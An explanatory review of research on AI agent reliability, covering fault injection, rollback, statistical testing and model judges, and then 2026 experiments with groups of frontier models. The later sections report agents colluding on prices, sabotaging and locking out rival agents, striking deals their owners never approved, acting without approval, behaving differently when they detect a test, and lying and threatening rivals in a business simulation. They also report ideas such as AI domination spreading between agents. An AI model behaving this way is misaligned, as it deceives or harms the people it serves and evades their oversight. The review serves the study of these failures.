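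Preventing every duplicate payment still leaves the agent unsure whether the payment happened. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) separated these two problems in 7,513 trials on each of two operating systems, using ten types of fault. The full system recorded each action before taking it, gave it a stable key and, after a crash, queried the receiving service for the outcome. It caused no repeated actions in 200 trials, compared with 117 in 200 for each of three simpler systems. With the query switched off, the system still caused no duplicates, but it could not establish the outcome in any of the 100 trials that crashed just after the action.

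This protection slowed the system down, and the full version handled about a seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one. The full version also marked an action as complete only after saving a record of it, so when saving the record failed, 75 of 100 actions remained unresolved. Xu replayed 96 recorded model responses instead of calling a model each time, so the trials did not test the risk that an agent rewrites its request.

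### What rollback and compensation can restore

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep long-term memory, distinguishes three kinds of rollback. A system can restore its own stored information, reverse a partly finished task, or undo an effect on the outside world, such as a payment or a deletion. The survey found that the last kind is the rarest.

Restoring an agent's state is useful when the damage has not spread beyond the agent. If the assessment agent has misread a policy but nobody has acted on the result, the insurer can return to a checkpoint and start again. The agent's memory and files must be restored together, or the agent may rely on a file that no longer exists. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that restores both and keeps information from the abandoned attempt, which could help the agent avoid the same mistake. The system reuses the recorded results of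 calls to outside services instead of sending the requests again.

Once the repairer has received the money, the insurer must offset the payment with a new action, called compensation. In the saga pattern, which comes from database engineering, designers split a long task into steps and pair each with a compensating step, such as a refund for a payment or a cancellation for an order. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes classifying actions in advance by whether they can be compensated fully, partly or not at all, and requiring explicit permission for the last group.

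Wang and colleagues point out that compensation can fail. The repairer may refuse to return the money or may already have cut the new door to size. Even a successful refund doesn't erase the first payment, which may have left the insurer short of cash for a day. When several agents work at once, another may already have acted on the payment, for instance by closing the case, and that action then needs correcting too.

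### How realistic the faults are

Of these studies, only Iannillo and colleagues based the mix of faults on recorded incidents. They collected 57,240 discussions of problems and code changes from 1,774 public MCP projects and had a language model classify them. They then calculated how common each type of failure was among the 13,824 usable ones and injected faults in the same proportions. Two researchers checked a sample of 117 discussions by hand and agreed closely with each other.

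This calibration covers how common each fault is relative to the others, not how often tools fail. The researchers set some details by hand, including the 30-second delay for late replies. Developers are also more likely to report a fault that keeps recurring than one that disappears after a minute, which may be why 91% of the faults were permanent. Iannillo and colleagues therefore call their mix a stress test, and a 60% loss of quality under it is not a forecast for everyday use.

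Zhou and colleagues took their fault types from 31 technical standards and earlier studies, but scheduled each type equally often. Gupta set the fault types and rates by hand. Li modelled the simulated services on the documented behaviour of real services, and Xu chose ten kinds of interruption. These choices are reasonable for comparing designs, but they provide no basis for estimating how often a real system will fail.

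Zhou and colleagues checked how network problems appear to agents. They disturbed the underlying connection in 3,600 runs, and 36% of these showed none of the symptoms they were looking for. Corrupted packets never led an agent to accept corrupted content, so altered messages like those in the main experiment are more likely to come from faulty software or the agents themselves than from a bad connection.

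Researchers can also have a language model write faults for a particular program. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026) tried this on the cloud software OpenStack and found that it saves work, but that a fault that runs and has an effect may not be one that would occur in practice. Many of these experiments introduced one fault at a time, while real outages can involve several at once. The AgentChaos project reports that combining several content faults raised the performance loss to as much as 86%.

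## Testing the behaviour of agents

Counting failures in a fault-injection experiment requires a way to tell whether each run was correct, which is hard even without injected faults. Suppose the assessment agent approves $3,900 for a repair on one run and $4,050 for the same repair on the next, with a different explanation each time. Both answers may be reasonable, in which case a test that accepts only one will raise a false alarm.

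An ordinary software test gives a program a fixed input and compares the output with the expected one. In *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, a position paper without experiments, Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) explain why this works poorly for agents. They call deciding whether a behaviour is correct the test oracle problem, which is especially hard for agents because many different answers to one request can be acceptable. For example, if an agent has to tell a policyholder that a claim is approved, a test that looks for the word "approved" would reject a good letter that says "we will pay for the repair" and accept one that says "not approved".

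An agent can behave differently from one run to the next, so a test can fail even when nobody has changed anything. The developers may not know whether the cause is a defect, an unlucky sample or a temporary problem with a tool.

The steps an agent takes can matter as much as its result. An agent that pays the right amount without checking whether the policy was in force has made a mistake, but the mistake appears only in the trace. Commercial tools display traces, but Huo and colleagues point out that these tools are mostly separate from the test suite. Developers who spot a bad step in a trace rarely turn it into an automatic check.

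### Testing the harness on its own

The harness is a conventional program, so conventional tests can cover much of it. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) describes how to do this by replacing the model with prepared replies, recording the trace and checking it automatically. For example, a test might give the insurer's harness a reply that requests a payment of "four thousand" where the payment tool expects a number, and check that the harness rejects the request. The paper supports the method with case studies but no measured comparison.

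Developers leave much of this code untested. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) examined ten popular open-source agents, including OpenClaw and OpenHands, and traced which parts of each harness depend on the model's output. The developers' own tests ran 44% of the lines in those parts. When the researchers planted small defects there, the tests detected an average of 34%, ranging from 4% for one agent to 71% for another. These parts were not clearly less well tested than the code as a whole, where the tests ran a larger share of lines (49%) but a smaller share of branches.

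Xiong and colleagues then built HarnessTester, which generates tests that follow the data formats and order of steps that the harness components require from one another. It found 122 bugs, 88 of them new, and developers had confirmed 69 by the time the paper appeared. On a collection of 250 old bugs, it detected 43 (17%), while the best competing tool detected two.

Tests that feed the harness prepared model replies cover only the replies somebody thought to prepare. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026) deals with bugs that appear only when the harness receives a particular model reply. Such bugs are a reason to also test the model and harness together.

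### Pass rates over repeated runs

When an agent's results vary between runs, the simplest approach is to repeat the test and report how often the agent passes. The strength of the conclusion then depends on the number of runs.

Suppose the insurer tests its system on 300 claims and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^300. Setting it to 5% gives the upper limit:

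(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.01.

The insurer can say with 95% confidence that its system fails on less than about 1% of claims. If it handles 10,000 claims a month, up to about 100 of them could still be wrong. Lowering this limit tenfold takes ten times as many runs without a failure, so a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs and one in a million takes about three million.

The calculation also requires the 300 claims to be a random sample of the claims the insurer will receive. Running one claim 300 times sets a limit for that claim alone. Running thirty claims ten times each gives less information than running 300 separate claims if some claims are much harder than others.

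An agent with a high success rate can still fail often. If it gets each claim right 90% of the time, its chance of getting eight in a row right is 0.9^8, or 43%. The same is true of a single claim with eight steps that must all succeed, if each step succeeds 90% of the time. Eight straight successes in a test are also weak evidence of reliability, because an agent with a success rate of only 69% would produce them 5% of the time.

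This assumes every claim is equally hard. If the agent always fails on hail damage, which makes up a tenth of claims, and always succeeds on everything else, its average is also 90%, but it will always pass eight repeats of a collision claim. Testers need many different claims to find the hard kinds, and repeated runs to find the claims the agent handles inconsistently.

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a framework for testing agents, adds an inconclusive verdict to the usual pass and fail. It calculates a 95% confidence interval, a range of true pass rates that fit the observed runs. The agent passes if the whole interval is at or above the required rate, fails if the whole interval is below it, and otherwise gets an inconclusive result. If the required rate is 85%, an agent that succeeds in 45 of 50 runs gets an inconclusive result because the interval stretches from about 79% to 96%. The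 result is still inconclusive at 90 of 100, but at 180 of 200 the lower end of the interval reaches 85.1% and the agent passes. Bhardwaj suggests automatically releasing agents that pass, blocking those that fail and referring inconclusive results to a person.

A test suite with many scenarios needs a further correction. If each of 50 scenarios has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. AgentAssay therefore requires stronger evidence for each alarm when there are more scenarios.

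### Noticing that an agent has got worse

Developers often want to know whether a new prompt or model has made the agent worse, which they call a regression. To have a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 90% chance of detecting a real drop from pass rate p to q, they need about

n = 8.56 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

runs of each version. A drop from 90% to 80% takes 215 runs of each, and a drop from 90% to 85% takes 746. Bhardwaj puts a complex run on a leading model at $5 to $15, so 100 runs of each of 50 scenarios would cost $25,000 to $75,000.

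A sequential test saves money by stopping as soon as the evidence is clear. Suppose the test must decide whether an agent's pass rate is 90% or 80%. It keeps a running score, which each success lowers by ln(0.9/0.8), about 0.12, and each failure raises by ln(0.2/0.1), about 0.69, so one failure cancels about six successes. With the error rates above, the agent passes when the score falls to −2.25 and fails when it rises to 2.89. Twenty straight successes are enough to pass. An agent whose true rate is 90% needs about 54 runs on average, because some of its runs will fail.

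Bhardwaj tried the framework on five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with tasks in online shopping, customer support and code generation. The 7,605 runs cost $227 in total. The sequential test stopped after an average of 22 runs instead of 100, a saving of 78%. But every run passed, and the saving would be smaller for an agent that sometimes fails, because failures delay the decision. The tasks were also small, averaging between 106 and 561 tokens per run depending on the model, so the runs cost far less than the $5 runs that make testing expensive.

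AgentAssay can also compare how two versions of an agent behave. It turns each trace into a "fingerprint" of 14 numbers describing features such as the mix of tools, number of steps, output length and cost, then tests whether the average fingerprint differs between the versions. Bhardwaj reports a detection power of 86% for this method and zero for pass-rate tests. However, the experiment contained no deliberate regressions and no pass rate had fallen, so pass-rate tests had nothing to detect. The 86% measures sensitivity to any change in behaviour, including harmless changes. Bhardwaj was still preparing experiments with deliberate regressions.

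The full system's reported saving of 100% comes from analysing old traces instead of running the agent. This works for checking what the agent has already done, but, as Bhardwaj acknowledges, comparing it with a new version still requires running the new version.

Testers can also save effort by running fewer tasks. *Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari and Olsthoorn, 2026) compared fourteen ways of choosing a subset of tasks from ten agent benchmarks without running the agent first. With a fifth of the tasks, category partition, which groups tasks by their characteristics and samples across the groups, gave the lowest median error in the estimated success rate on five of the ten benchmarks. But a good estimate of the average is not enough to support a safety claim, because a rare and dangerous failure may occur only in the tasks that nobody ran.

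### Rules that every run must keep

A tester can know what the agent must never do without knowing the right payout. The insurer's rules might be that no payment exceeds the approved amount, that every payment follows an assessment, and that no claim receives two payments for the same repair. A behavioural contract is a set of such rules, written so that software can check them against a trace.

These checks address the problem that correctness depends on the path, and they take little effort because they work on recorded runs. One violation in a real trace proves that the agent can break the rule, but a clean record is weaker evidence, since 300 clean traces are again consistent with a violation rate of 1%. Under Bhardwaj's statistical definition, an agent satisfies a contract if it complies at more than a set rate over a number of consecutive observations and a measure of drift in its behaviour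 stays below a limit. An agent can therefore satisfy a contract that it sometimes violates, so an insurer that requires zero violations should not treat satisfaction as evidence that there were none.

Rules must allow legitimate variation. A rule that the assessment comes before the payment lets an agent handle a claim in many ways. If the rule instead listed five tool calls in a fixed order, an agent would fail the test for looking at a blurred photograph twice.

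The insurer can apply such rules only to its own traces, so it can't check that the repairer's agent looked at the photograph before quoting.

### Changes with a known effect

Metamorphic testing compares two runs, so the tester doesn't need to know the correct output for either. The tester changes the input between runs in a way that should have a known effect on the output. In an insurance claim, for example, uploading the same photographs in a different order should leave the payout unchanged. If the policyholder's excess, the part of the damage they pay themselves, rises by $100, the payout on a $4,000 repair should fall by $100.

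The tester can check for the misread date from the earlier example by submitting one form with "03-07-2026" and another with "3 July 2026". If the claims agent reads the month first, the two case files will show different dates, and the tester can see that something is wrong without looking up the date of the accident.

Some pairs of agent runs will disagree by chance. If an agent approves a borderline claim 90% of the time, two runs on the same input disagree with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%. A tester who swaps the photographs and sees 18% of decisions change has found no evidence that their order matters. The tester needs to compare the disagreement rate for changed inputs with the rate for identical ones.

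Bhardwaj lists several families of such relations for agents. Some involve reordering documents or tools, some involve adding a little irrelevant text, and some check fixed properties such as the output format or a word limit. Others cover chains of agents, such as requiring that a correct result from the claims agent lead to a correct result from the assessment agent at some minimum rate. Whether agents that work well individually also work well together is a separate question.

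Metamorphic testing finds only errors that one of the chosen changes exposes, so a consistent mistake can pass every test. For example, an agent that never deducts tax will be wrong by the same amount whatever the order of the photographs.

### Planted defects as a test of the tests

Mutation testing measures how well a test suite detects defects. The tester plants small defects, called mutants, in the code and runs the tests. A mutant is "killed" if a test detects it, and the mutation score is the share of mutants killed. Xiong and colleagues used this method to obtain the 34% they report for harness code. Fault injection also introduces faults deliberately, but to test whether the system tolerates them.

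Bhardwaj extends the idea to an agent's prompts, tools, models and context. A mutation can drop an instruction, remove a tool, swap in a weaker model or cut off part of the input. Suppose the insurer has fixed the date problem with the instruction "dates are day first". A tester deletes it and runs the suite. If every form in the suite has an unambiguous date such as 25-07-2026, all the tests still pass. The mutant survives, which shows that the suite cannot detect the fault the instruction was meant to prevent.

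Variation between runs makes the score harder to interpret. Under Bhardwaj's definition, any change of verdict kills a mutant. In the earlier example with a required rate of 85%, 180 successes in 200 runs is a pass and 179 is inconclusive, so one chance failure can kill a mutant that doesn't affect the agent's behaviour.

Some mutants are harmless and should not count towards the score, but nobody can identify them with certainty. For example, replacing "summarize" with "condense" may leave behaviour unchanged, in which case no test should detect it. AgentAssay treats a mutant as harmless if enough runs show no significant difference. Suppose a suite kills 12 of 20 mutants and scores 60%. Excluding five of the eight survivors as harmless raises the score to 80%. Some of those five may be real defects that the tests were too weak to find, so the rule can reward a weak suite. Bhardwaj acknowledges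 that it may inflate the score.

Even a perfect mutation score shows only that the tests catch the defects somebody planted. AgentAssay includes a theorem that links the score to the chance of catching a real regression, but the theorem assumes that tests that catch simple defects also catch complicated ones. Good evidence supports that assumption for ordinary code, but nobody has tested it at scale for prompts and tools.

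Another way to judge a test suite is to estimate how much of the agent's behaviour it has covered. AgentAssay uses a formula that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have not yet seen. If the tests have produced d distinct sequences of actions, f₁ of them once and f₂ of them twice, the estimated total is d + f₁²/(2f₂). With 40 sequences, 12 seen once and six seen twice, the estimate is 52, so the tests have covered about 77% of the estimated total. Huo and colleagues note that there is no widely accepted standard for how much testing an agent needs, and that teams mostly rely on their own judgment.

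### A second model as judge

Many questions about an agent's work need judgment, such as whether a letter explains a rejection fairly. A person can read a few hundred letters, but for more than that, developers often use a second language model as the judge, which creates a new source of error.

Suppose the judge accepts correct work with probability a and wrong work with probability b. If the agent is right with probability p, the measured pass rate is

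a·p + b·(1 − p).

If the judge passes 95% of correct runs (a = 0.95) and 30% of incorrect ones (b = 0.30), an agent that is right 90% of the time scores 88.5%, and one that is right 80% of the time scores 82%. The judge's errors shrink the ten-point drop to 6.5 points, so detecting it takes 506 runs of each version instead of 215. Missed failures also weaken the evidence from a clean record. If the judge overlooks half of all failures, 300 runs without a reported failure give an upper bound of 2% on the true failure rate instead of 1%.

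In *LOGICHUNTER*, Long, Zhao and Wang (2026) measured how much better a judge becomes when it can investigate. They tested LangChain, LlamaIndex and CrewAI, which are frameworks for building agents. Models write unusual but valid test programs, each with checks on what should happen, and ordinary software filters out duplicates and broken tests. An agent then acts as judge, reading the framework's source code and documentation and running small experiments before it decides whether the framework is at fault. LogicHunter reports a bug only if four separate sessions of the judge agree.

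It found 40 new bugs, of which developers had confirmed 30 and fixed 26. Thirty-two were silent. In one of these, LlamaIndex was supposed to ignore facts it had already stored, but it kept facts in one data type and looked for duplicates in another, so it never found any and stored the same facts again. An agent that searches such a store may give repeated facts too much weight.

To measure the judge's accuracy, two developers labelled 1,000 failed tests by hand. Only 28 came from genuine bugs.

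| Judge | Alarms that were real bugs | Real bugs found | False alarms among 972 non-bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, sees the test and the error | 12% | 95% | 19% |
| GPT-5-mini, also sees documentation | 13% | 89% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2, sees the test and the error | 29% | 59% | 4% |
| GPT-5.2, also sees documentation | 29% | 66% | 5% |
| GPT-5-mini, investigates | 91% | 72% | 0.2% |

The GPT-5.2 judge correctly dismissed about 96% of the non-bugs, but most of its alarms were false. It raised about 41 false alarms on the 972 non-bugs (a rate of 4.24%), and there were only 28 bugs to find. Any judge that looks for rare failures has this problem. For example, an insurer would face it when checking an agent that errs on 1% of claims.

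The investigating judge raised about two false alarms per thousand tests, but it missed more than a quarter of the real bugs. On a separate set of 31 bugs that developers had already fixed, it found 61%, fewer than the other judges, partly because some bugs need a complicated set-up before the judge can confirm them. Much of its precision came from requiring four sessions to agree. Without that requirement, its precision fell to 67%, but the share of bugs it found rose to 86%. Requiring agreement suits a team that wants few false reports. The insurer might drop the requirement for a safety test, where missing a failure is worse than spending an hour on a false alarm.

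In the study by Long and colleagues, the judge could check source code and documentation. A judge of insurance letters has less to go on, so these figures probably overstate how well it would perform. Bhardwaj recommends fixed checks where possible and several runs of the judge otherwise, but repeated runs of one model will not remove an error that it makes every time.

### What developers test in practice

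Most of these methods are more common in papers than in projects. *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) also covers applications built on the frameworks, and found that developers mostly test tools and workflows and seldom test prompts. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (2026) covers 157 open-source agent projects and reports that tests of unusual inputs, attacks or failures across several tool calls remain rare.

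*Tangent*, another 2026 study cited by Huo and colleagues, found that only 7–8% of tests in open-source agent projects covered anything beyond basic function, such as security, speed or recovery from a broken tool. Most of that 7–8% covered security. Developers therefore rarely test recovery, although a company that connects its agent to other companies' agents depends heavily on it.

These surveys cover only public code. A large insurer may test far more thoroughly in private, and a test file in a repository doesn't prove that anybody runs it. Testing is more prominent in research. Ge, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents*, reviewed 355 papers and found that testing accounts for the largest share of contributions. They also found that most evaluations are controlled experiments and that evidence from sustained operation is limited.

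### What a pass leaves open

A passing test result applies only to the version of the system tested, the kind of input used and the judge that scored it. Each of these is hard to keep fixed when the agents belong to several owners.

The number of possible situations grows quickly with the number of agents. If each of ten agents can be in four states, such as idle, waiting, working on old information and working on current information, there are 4^10, or 1,048,576, joint states. A suite of 300 runs that each checked one joint state would cover 0.03% of them. The 1% limit from 300 clean runs still holds for the ordinary mix of situations, because a random sample doesn't have to include every state. But it gives almost no information about a combination that occurs once in 100,000 claims, even one that empties an account.

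Testers need fewer runs if they cover every combination of states for each pair of agents instead of every joint state of the whole system. Ten agents with four states each form 45 pairs with 16 combinations per pair, or 720 in total. Each run covers 45 of these, so a few dozen well-chosen runs are enough. These runs can miss a fault that occurs only when three agents are in particular states at once. The tester must also be able to put each agent into a chosen state, which the insurer cannot do with the repairer's agent.

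The model behind an agent can change while its name and interface stay the same. Bhardwaj gives a hypothetical example of a support agent that sends 93% of customers' requests to the right department on Monday and 71% on Wednesday, after the provider updates the model without notice. By the formula above, detecting a drop of that size would take about 48 runs of each version, so the insurer could find it with a short daily test of its own agents. To test the repairer's agent in the same way, the insurer would need permission to send it invented claims. Without that permission, it can only watch for changes in the real quotes.

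New kinds of input invalidate the sample. If the insurer tested in summer, none of its 300 claims involve cars that skidded on ice. If its customers start using AI agents to fill in the forms, the forms may contain errors that people never made.

A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Developers have reported models whose reasoning includes remarks that a situation looks like a test. Invented claims are often recognisable by details such as round numbers, a customer called John Smith or a bank that always answers instantly. If the model is more careful when it detects a test, 300 clean runs put a limit only on its failure rate under observation, and more runs of the same kind would have the same bias. The insurer can use old claims that keep their messy details, or mix test claims into the live queue and stop the resulting payments. It can also compare the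 agent's habits, such as how often it checks a policy, in tests and in real work. A difference would be a warning sign, but finding none would not prove that the model had failed to detect the tests.

### Statistical evidence and built-in limits

For a bounded task, statistical testing may well be enough. If an insurer's agent sorts incoming claims into eight departments and a wrong choice delays a claim by a day, the insurer can test a few thousand real claims, set an acceptable error rate and repeat the test after each change. Bhardwaj favours this approach because proving properties of the whole agent would require an explicit model of all its possible states, and natural language makes their number practically infinite.

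Safety claims are harder to support with test runs. Testing for a failure rate of one in a million takes millions of runs, and Butler and Finelli's argument about life-critical software applies here too. An adversary also doesn't choose inputs at random. The other approach is to specify formally what the system may do and have ordinary software enforce the specification while the system runs. The payment service could refuse any payment that exceeds the approved amount, lacks a recorded assessment or reuses a reference. Engineers can test this small program exhaustively or even prove it correct. Its protection holds in all million joint states, whatever the model does and whether or not it detects that it is being tested.

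That guarantee holds only if the agent has no other way to send money. The service must also look up the approved amount at the moment of payment, or it will repeat the mistake of the purchasing agent that kept to an outdated limit. Finally, the specification must contain the right rule, and nobody can write a formal rule for whether a scratched door needs replacing. If the assessment agent approves $4,000 for a door that needed only paint, the service will pay it.

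The disagreement therefore depends mostly on how much a single failure can cost. With a hard limit of $5,000 per payment, a 1% failure rate on 10,000 claims a month puts at most $500,000 a month at risk. That may be too much for the insurer, but it can compare that amount with the cost of human reviewers. Without the limit, the same test result doesn't show how large the loss could be. Runtime checks can limit the damage from each failure, and statistical tests can then estimate how often failures occur within those limits.

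Huo and colleagues advise companies to combine testing before release with monitoring afterwards. Before release, companies should record traces, set acceptance criteria for repeated runs, test complete workflows in a copy of the real environment, decide which actions need a person's approval and prepare a procedure for undoing changes. After release, they should set up automatic alerts for unusual sequences of steps, give users a way to report failures and try to correct a failed run before giving up on it. If the repairer's agent orders the wrong door, the insurer's checks cannot prevent the order, but they can delay payment until a person has looked at the photograph.

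## Experiments with groups of frontier models

Even if the insurer's claims agent and assessment agent each pass every test, the insurer doesn't know how they will behave when they share a server, rely on each other's reports or pursue conflicting instructions. In 2026, researchers put groups of frontier models, the most capable models of the time, into such situations. Several groups failed in ways that testing one agent could not have revealed.

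Much of the evidence comes from *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) by Anthropic, the developer of Claude. All the agents were Claude models from several generations: Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the newer Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and the more capable Mythos Preview and Mythos 5.

### Agents that all make the same choice

In one experiment, 30 agents built on the same model started work on a computer game at the same moment. Eighteen of them created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) named "mvp-game-loop".

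A duplicate name is easy to fix, but the same tendency can overload a system. Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues for a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, the agents wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117, about one in 20,000. If only one agent used this tactic, it might well finish its jobs and pass a test. The queue could limit how often each agent may request a slot, or the agents could agree on rules in a shared forum, though Anthropic cautions that a forum works only if the agents are inclined to cooperate.

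Similar behaviour can also weaken competition. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell the same product, with identical costs and instructions to maximise their own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they read the public listings and matched each other's prices to the penny. Anthropic also calls this collusion, but identical prices alone don't prove it, because sellers with equal costs would also charge the same price if they competed fully. The gap between price and cost is better evidence. An insurer that collects quotes from three repairers' agents would have the same difficulty telling collusion from competition.

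### Trusting other agents too much or too little

Another experiment tested whether an agent notices that one of its sources is lying. The agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, using reports from four scripted sources. The reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report. As the dishonest source lied more often, Mythos 5 kept making the right choice about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. The agent had no warning that a source might be unreliable, though an insurer could give its own agent one.

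Anthropic also tested the opposite problem, in which a group has to listen to one member who knows something the others don't. Suppose four agents vote on an insurance claim. All four have seen photographs that support paying it, but only one knows that the damage occurred before the policy began. That agent has to recognise that its information matters, and the others have to believe it.

In 400 such discussions per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the right option about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing between the two options, because the shared facts favoured the wrong one. A single agent that had all the facts was right nearly every time, so testing agents individually would not have revealed the problem.

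More scepticism would help the group resist a liar but make it harder for a lone informed agent to persuade the others. If only the repairer's agent reports hidden rust, it could be trying to inflate the bill, or it could be reporting the most important fact in the case. The insurer needs a way to check the report, such as a photograph or a second inspection.

### Three agents with incompatible goals

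In one Anthropic experiment, three copies of the same model had to translate a program running on a shared server into three different programming languages. None had information about the others at the start. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times per model, for up to four hours each time.

All the models soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other's work. Anthropic sorted the outcomes into four groups: force, when one agent shut the others out; passivity, when all but one gave up; truce, when all three agreed to stop; and runs that never settled.

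With Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce, whereas most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or stayed unresolved. In the better runs, agents worked out that the others had conflicting instructions rather than hostile intentions, undid the damage and asked a person to decide.

The 98% figure describes only how the runs ended. In some runs with Mythos models, one agent shut the others out and later restored their access. Even a temporary lockout would be a serious incident on a server that customers were using. Tighter permissions could have prevented the lockout, but they would not have resolved the conflict between the instructions.

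A truce can also go against what the agents' users want. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which language made the program fastest, and the losers gave up their tasks. One agent had looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour its own language. If each of the three agents had belonged to a different company, two agents would have abandoned their owners' instructions under a deal that no owner had approved.

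### When safe agents form an unsafe group

A safety property composes if a group has it whenever every member has it. Anderson wrote the essay *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026) partly in response to an attack by OpenAI agents on the company Hugging Face, and argues in it that many safety properties do not compose. The clearest theoretical example is corrigibility, an agent's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off.

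The theory starts with one agent that can act, wait for a person's approval or switch itself off. If it is unsure whether its action would help, it has a reason to wait, because the person can stop a harmful action. Suppose its belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and a higher β means that the person makes more mistakes. The agent then waits if

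|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β).

When σ and β are both 1, it waits if it expects a value between −0.5 and 0.5. Above 0.5 it is confident enough to act without asking.

Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, add a second agent. In their example, two countries each have an AI system that detects a threat to undersea cables. The value of each choice to one system depends on what the other does:

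| This system | Other acts | Other waits | Other is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Waits | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Switches off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the other system is off, waiting is best, so each system is corrigible on its own. If both wait, each gets 6 and neither can gain by acting instead. But if each expects the other to act, acting is worth 3 and waiting only 2, so both may act without approval even though each would get more if both waited.

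The two countries are rivals, but the problem can also arise between agents that want the same outcome. Agrawal and colleagues prove that corrigibility composes if the value of several actions together equals the sum of their separate values. The result can fail if the combined value differs even slightly from that sum. Suppose one agent orders a door and another books the paint shop. Each expects its action to be worth 0.4 alone, and doing both adds 0.15. An agent that expects the other to go ahead values its own contribution at 0.55, which is above the limit of 0.5, so it acts without asking.

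The theorem shows only that a group can fail. In the example with two countries, waiting together is also a stable outcome, but a group counts as incorrigible under the definition if even one stable outcome has an agent that prefers not to wait. The agents also choose simultaneously, have fixed beliefs and cannot talk to each other. If the ordering software rejects any order without a person's approval, the agents can no longer act alone.

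### Organisations compared with single agents

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, looked for failures of composition in practice. They gave the same twelve tasks to single agents and to organisations (groups of agents with different roles and a common goal). In ten tasks, based on cases where US federal agencies had taken action against companies, the agents had to write business proposals. In the other two, they had to write software. One program recommended news articles and could gain views by spreading false stories. The other chose which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis and could save money by missing cases.

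With the older model Opus 4.1, organisations did better than single agents on the business goals and worse on ethics. A language model graded the proposals from 1 to 7 against principles Anthropic had published for Claude, and single agents scored 2.92 points higher. Single agents refused more tasks, which raised their score, but the gap was still 2.27 points without the refusals. People who rated 74 proposals without knowing their origin also found the organisations' proposals less ethical.

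The transcripts suggest two causes. When a manager divided up a task, agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, considered only their own part. Agents with broader roles did raise ethical concerns, but the others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. In the software teams, reviewers often ran only the existing tests before approving the work. As in the fault-injection experiments, when a handoff left out a requirement, the agent that needed it often never received it.

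The newer Opus 4.5 closed most of the gap in two of the three settings. The table gives the organisations' shortfall in ethics on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Setting | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Business proposals | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| News recommendations | 0.14 | 0.14 |

In the two settings where the ethical gap nearly closed, the organisations also lost most of their advantage on business goals. For news recommendations, Opus 4.5 improved single agents and organisations equally, so the gap stayed the same. Training the individual model better can therefore help the group, but a developer has to test the group to find out whether it did.

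Shen and colleagues did not find a clear gap with OpenAI's models. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics in both arrangements, and GPT-5-mini struggled to follow the organisation's email format. The results disprove the general assumption that a group of well-behaved agents will behave at least as well as one of them, but they don't show how often ordinary organisations of agents behave badly, because the tasks deliberately set profit against ethics.

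Developers seldom test models in groups before release. As of August 2026, Anderson had found only two examples in system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models. One was a set of basic group tests for Claude Opus 5, and the other was Vending Bench Arena, in which agents run competing vending businesses. According to Anderson, Claude began to lie, form cartels and threaten rivals in Vending Bench Arena after Anthropic had trained it on business tasks and on resisting hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8, which suggests that training an agent to resist others can make it behave worse in a group.

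### Harmful ideas that spread poorly

A single compromised agent could corrupt a large network if bad behaviour passed easily between agents. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) found in *Mind Viruses* that this danger is real but currently limited. They studied ideas and goals that lead an agent to pass them on, and used a language model to write and improve messages that spread them.

In one setting, six agents worked on a shared coding project, and one had instructions to spread an idea. A harmless enthusiasm for whales spread in every model the researchers tested with it. The idea that AI should dominate humans spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash and a Qwen model, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Ideas spread poorly when they had to pass through a single agent to reach the rest of the group.

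In the other setting, a chain of agents met in pairs and, between meetings, remembered only what they had saved in files. Agents that had saved the message in the file that defines their standing instructions passed it on in 55% of meetings. At that rate, each must meet about two agents that haven't received the message for it to keep spreading. When the message was in another file, the rate was 17%, so each must meet about six.

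A short warning about ideas that try to spread themselves almost completely stopped transmission. The warning still worked against new messages that the researchers developed to get past it, and warned agents sometimes persuaded others to delete the message. The same method of improving messages also failed on a copy of a social network for agents, where other posts diluted the message and agents were more suspicious. On Moltbook, a real network of this kind, Papadopoulos and colleagues found several attempts at spreading such ideas but no evidence that any was very successful.

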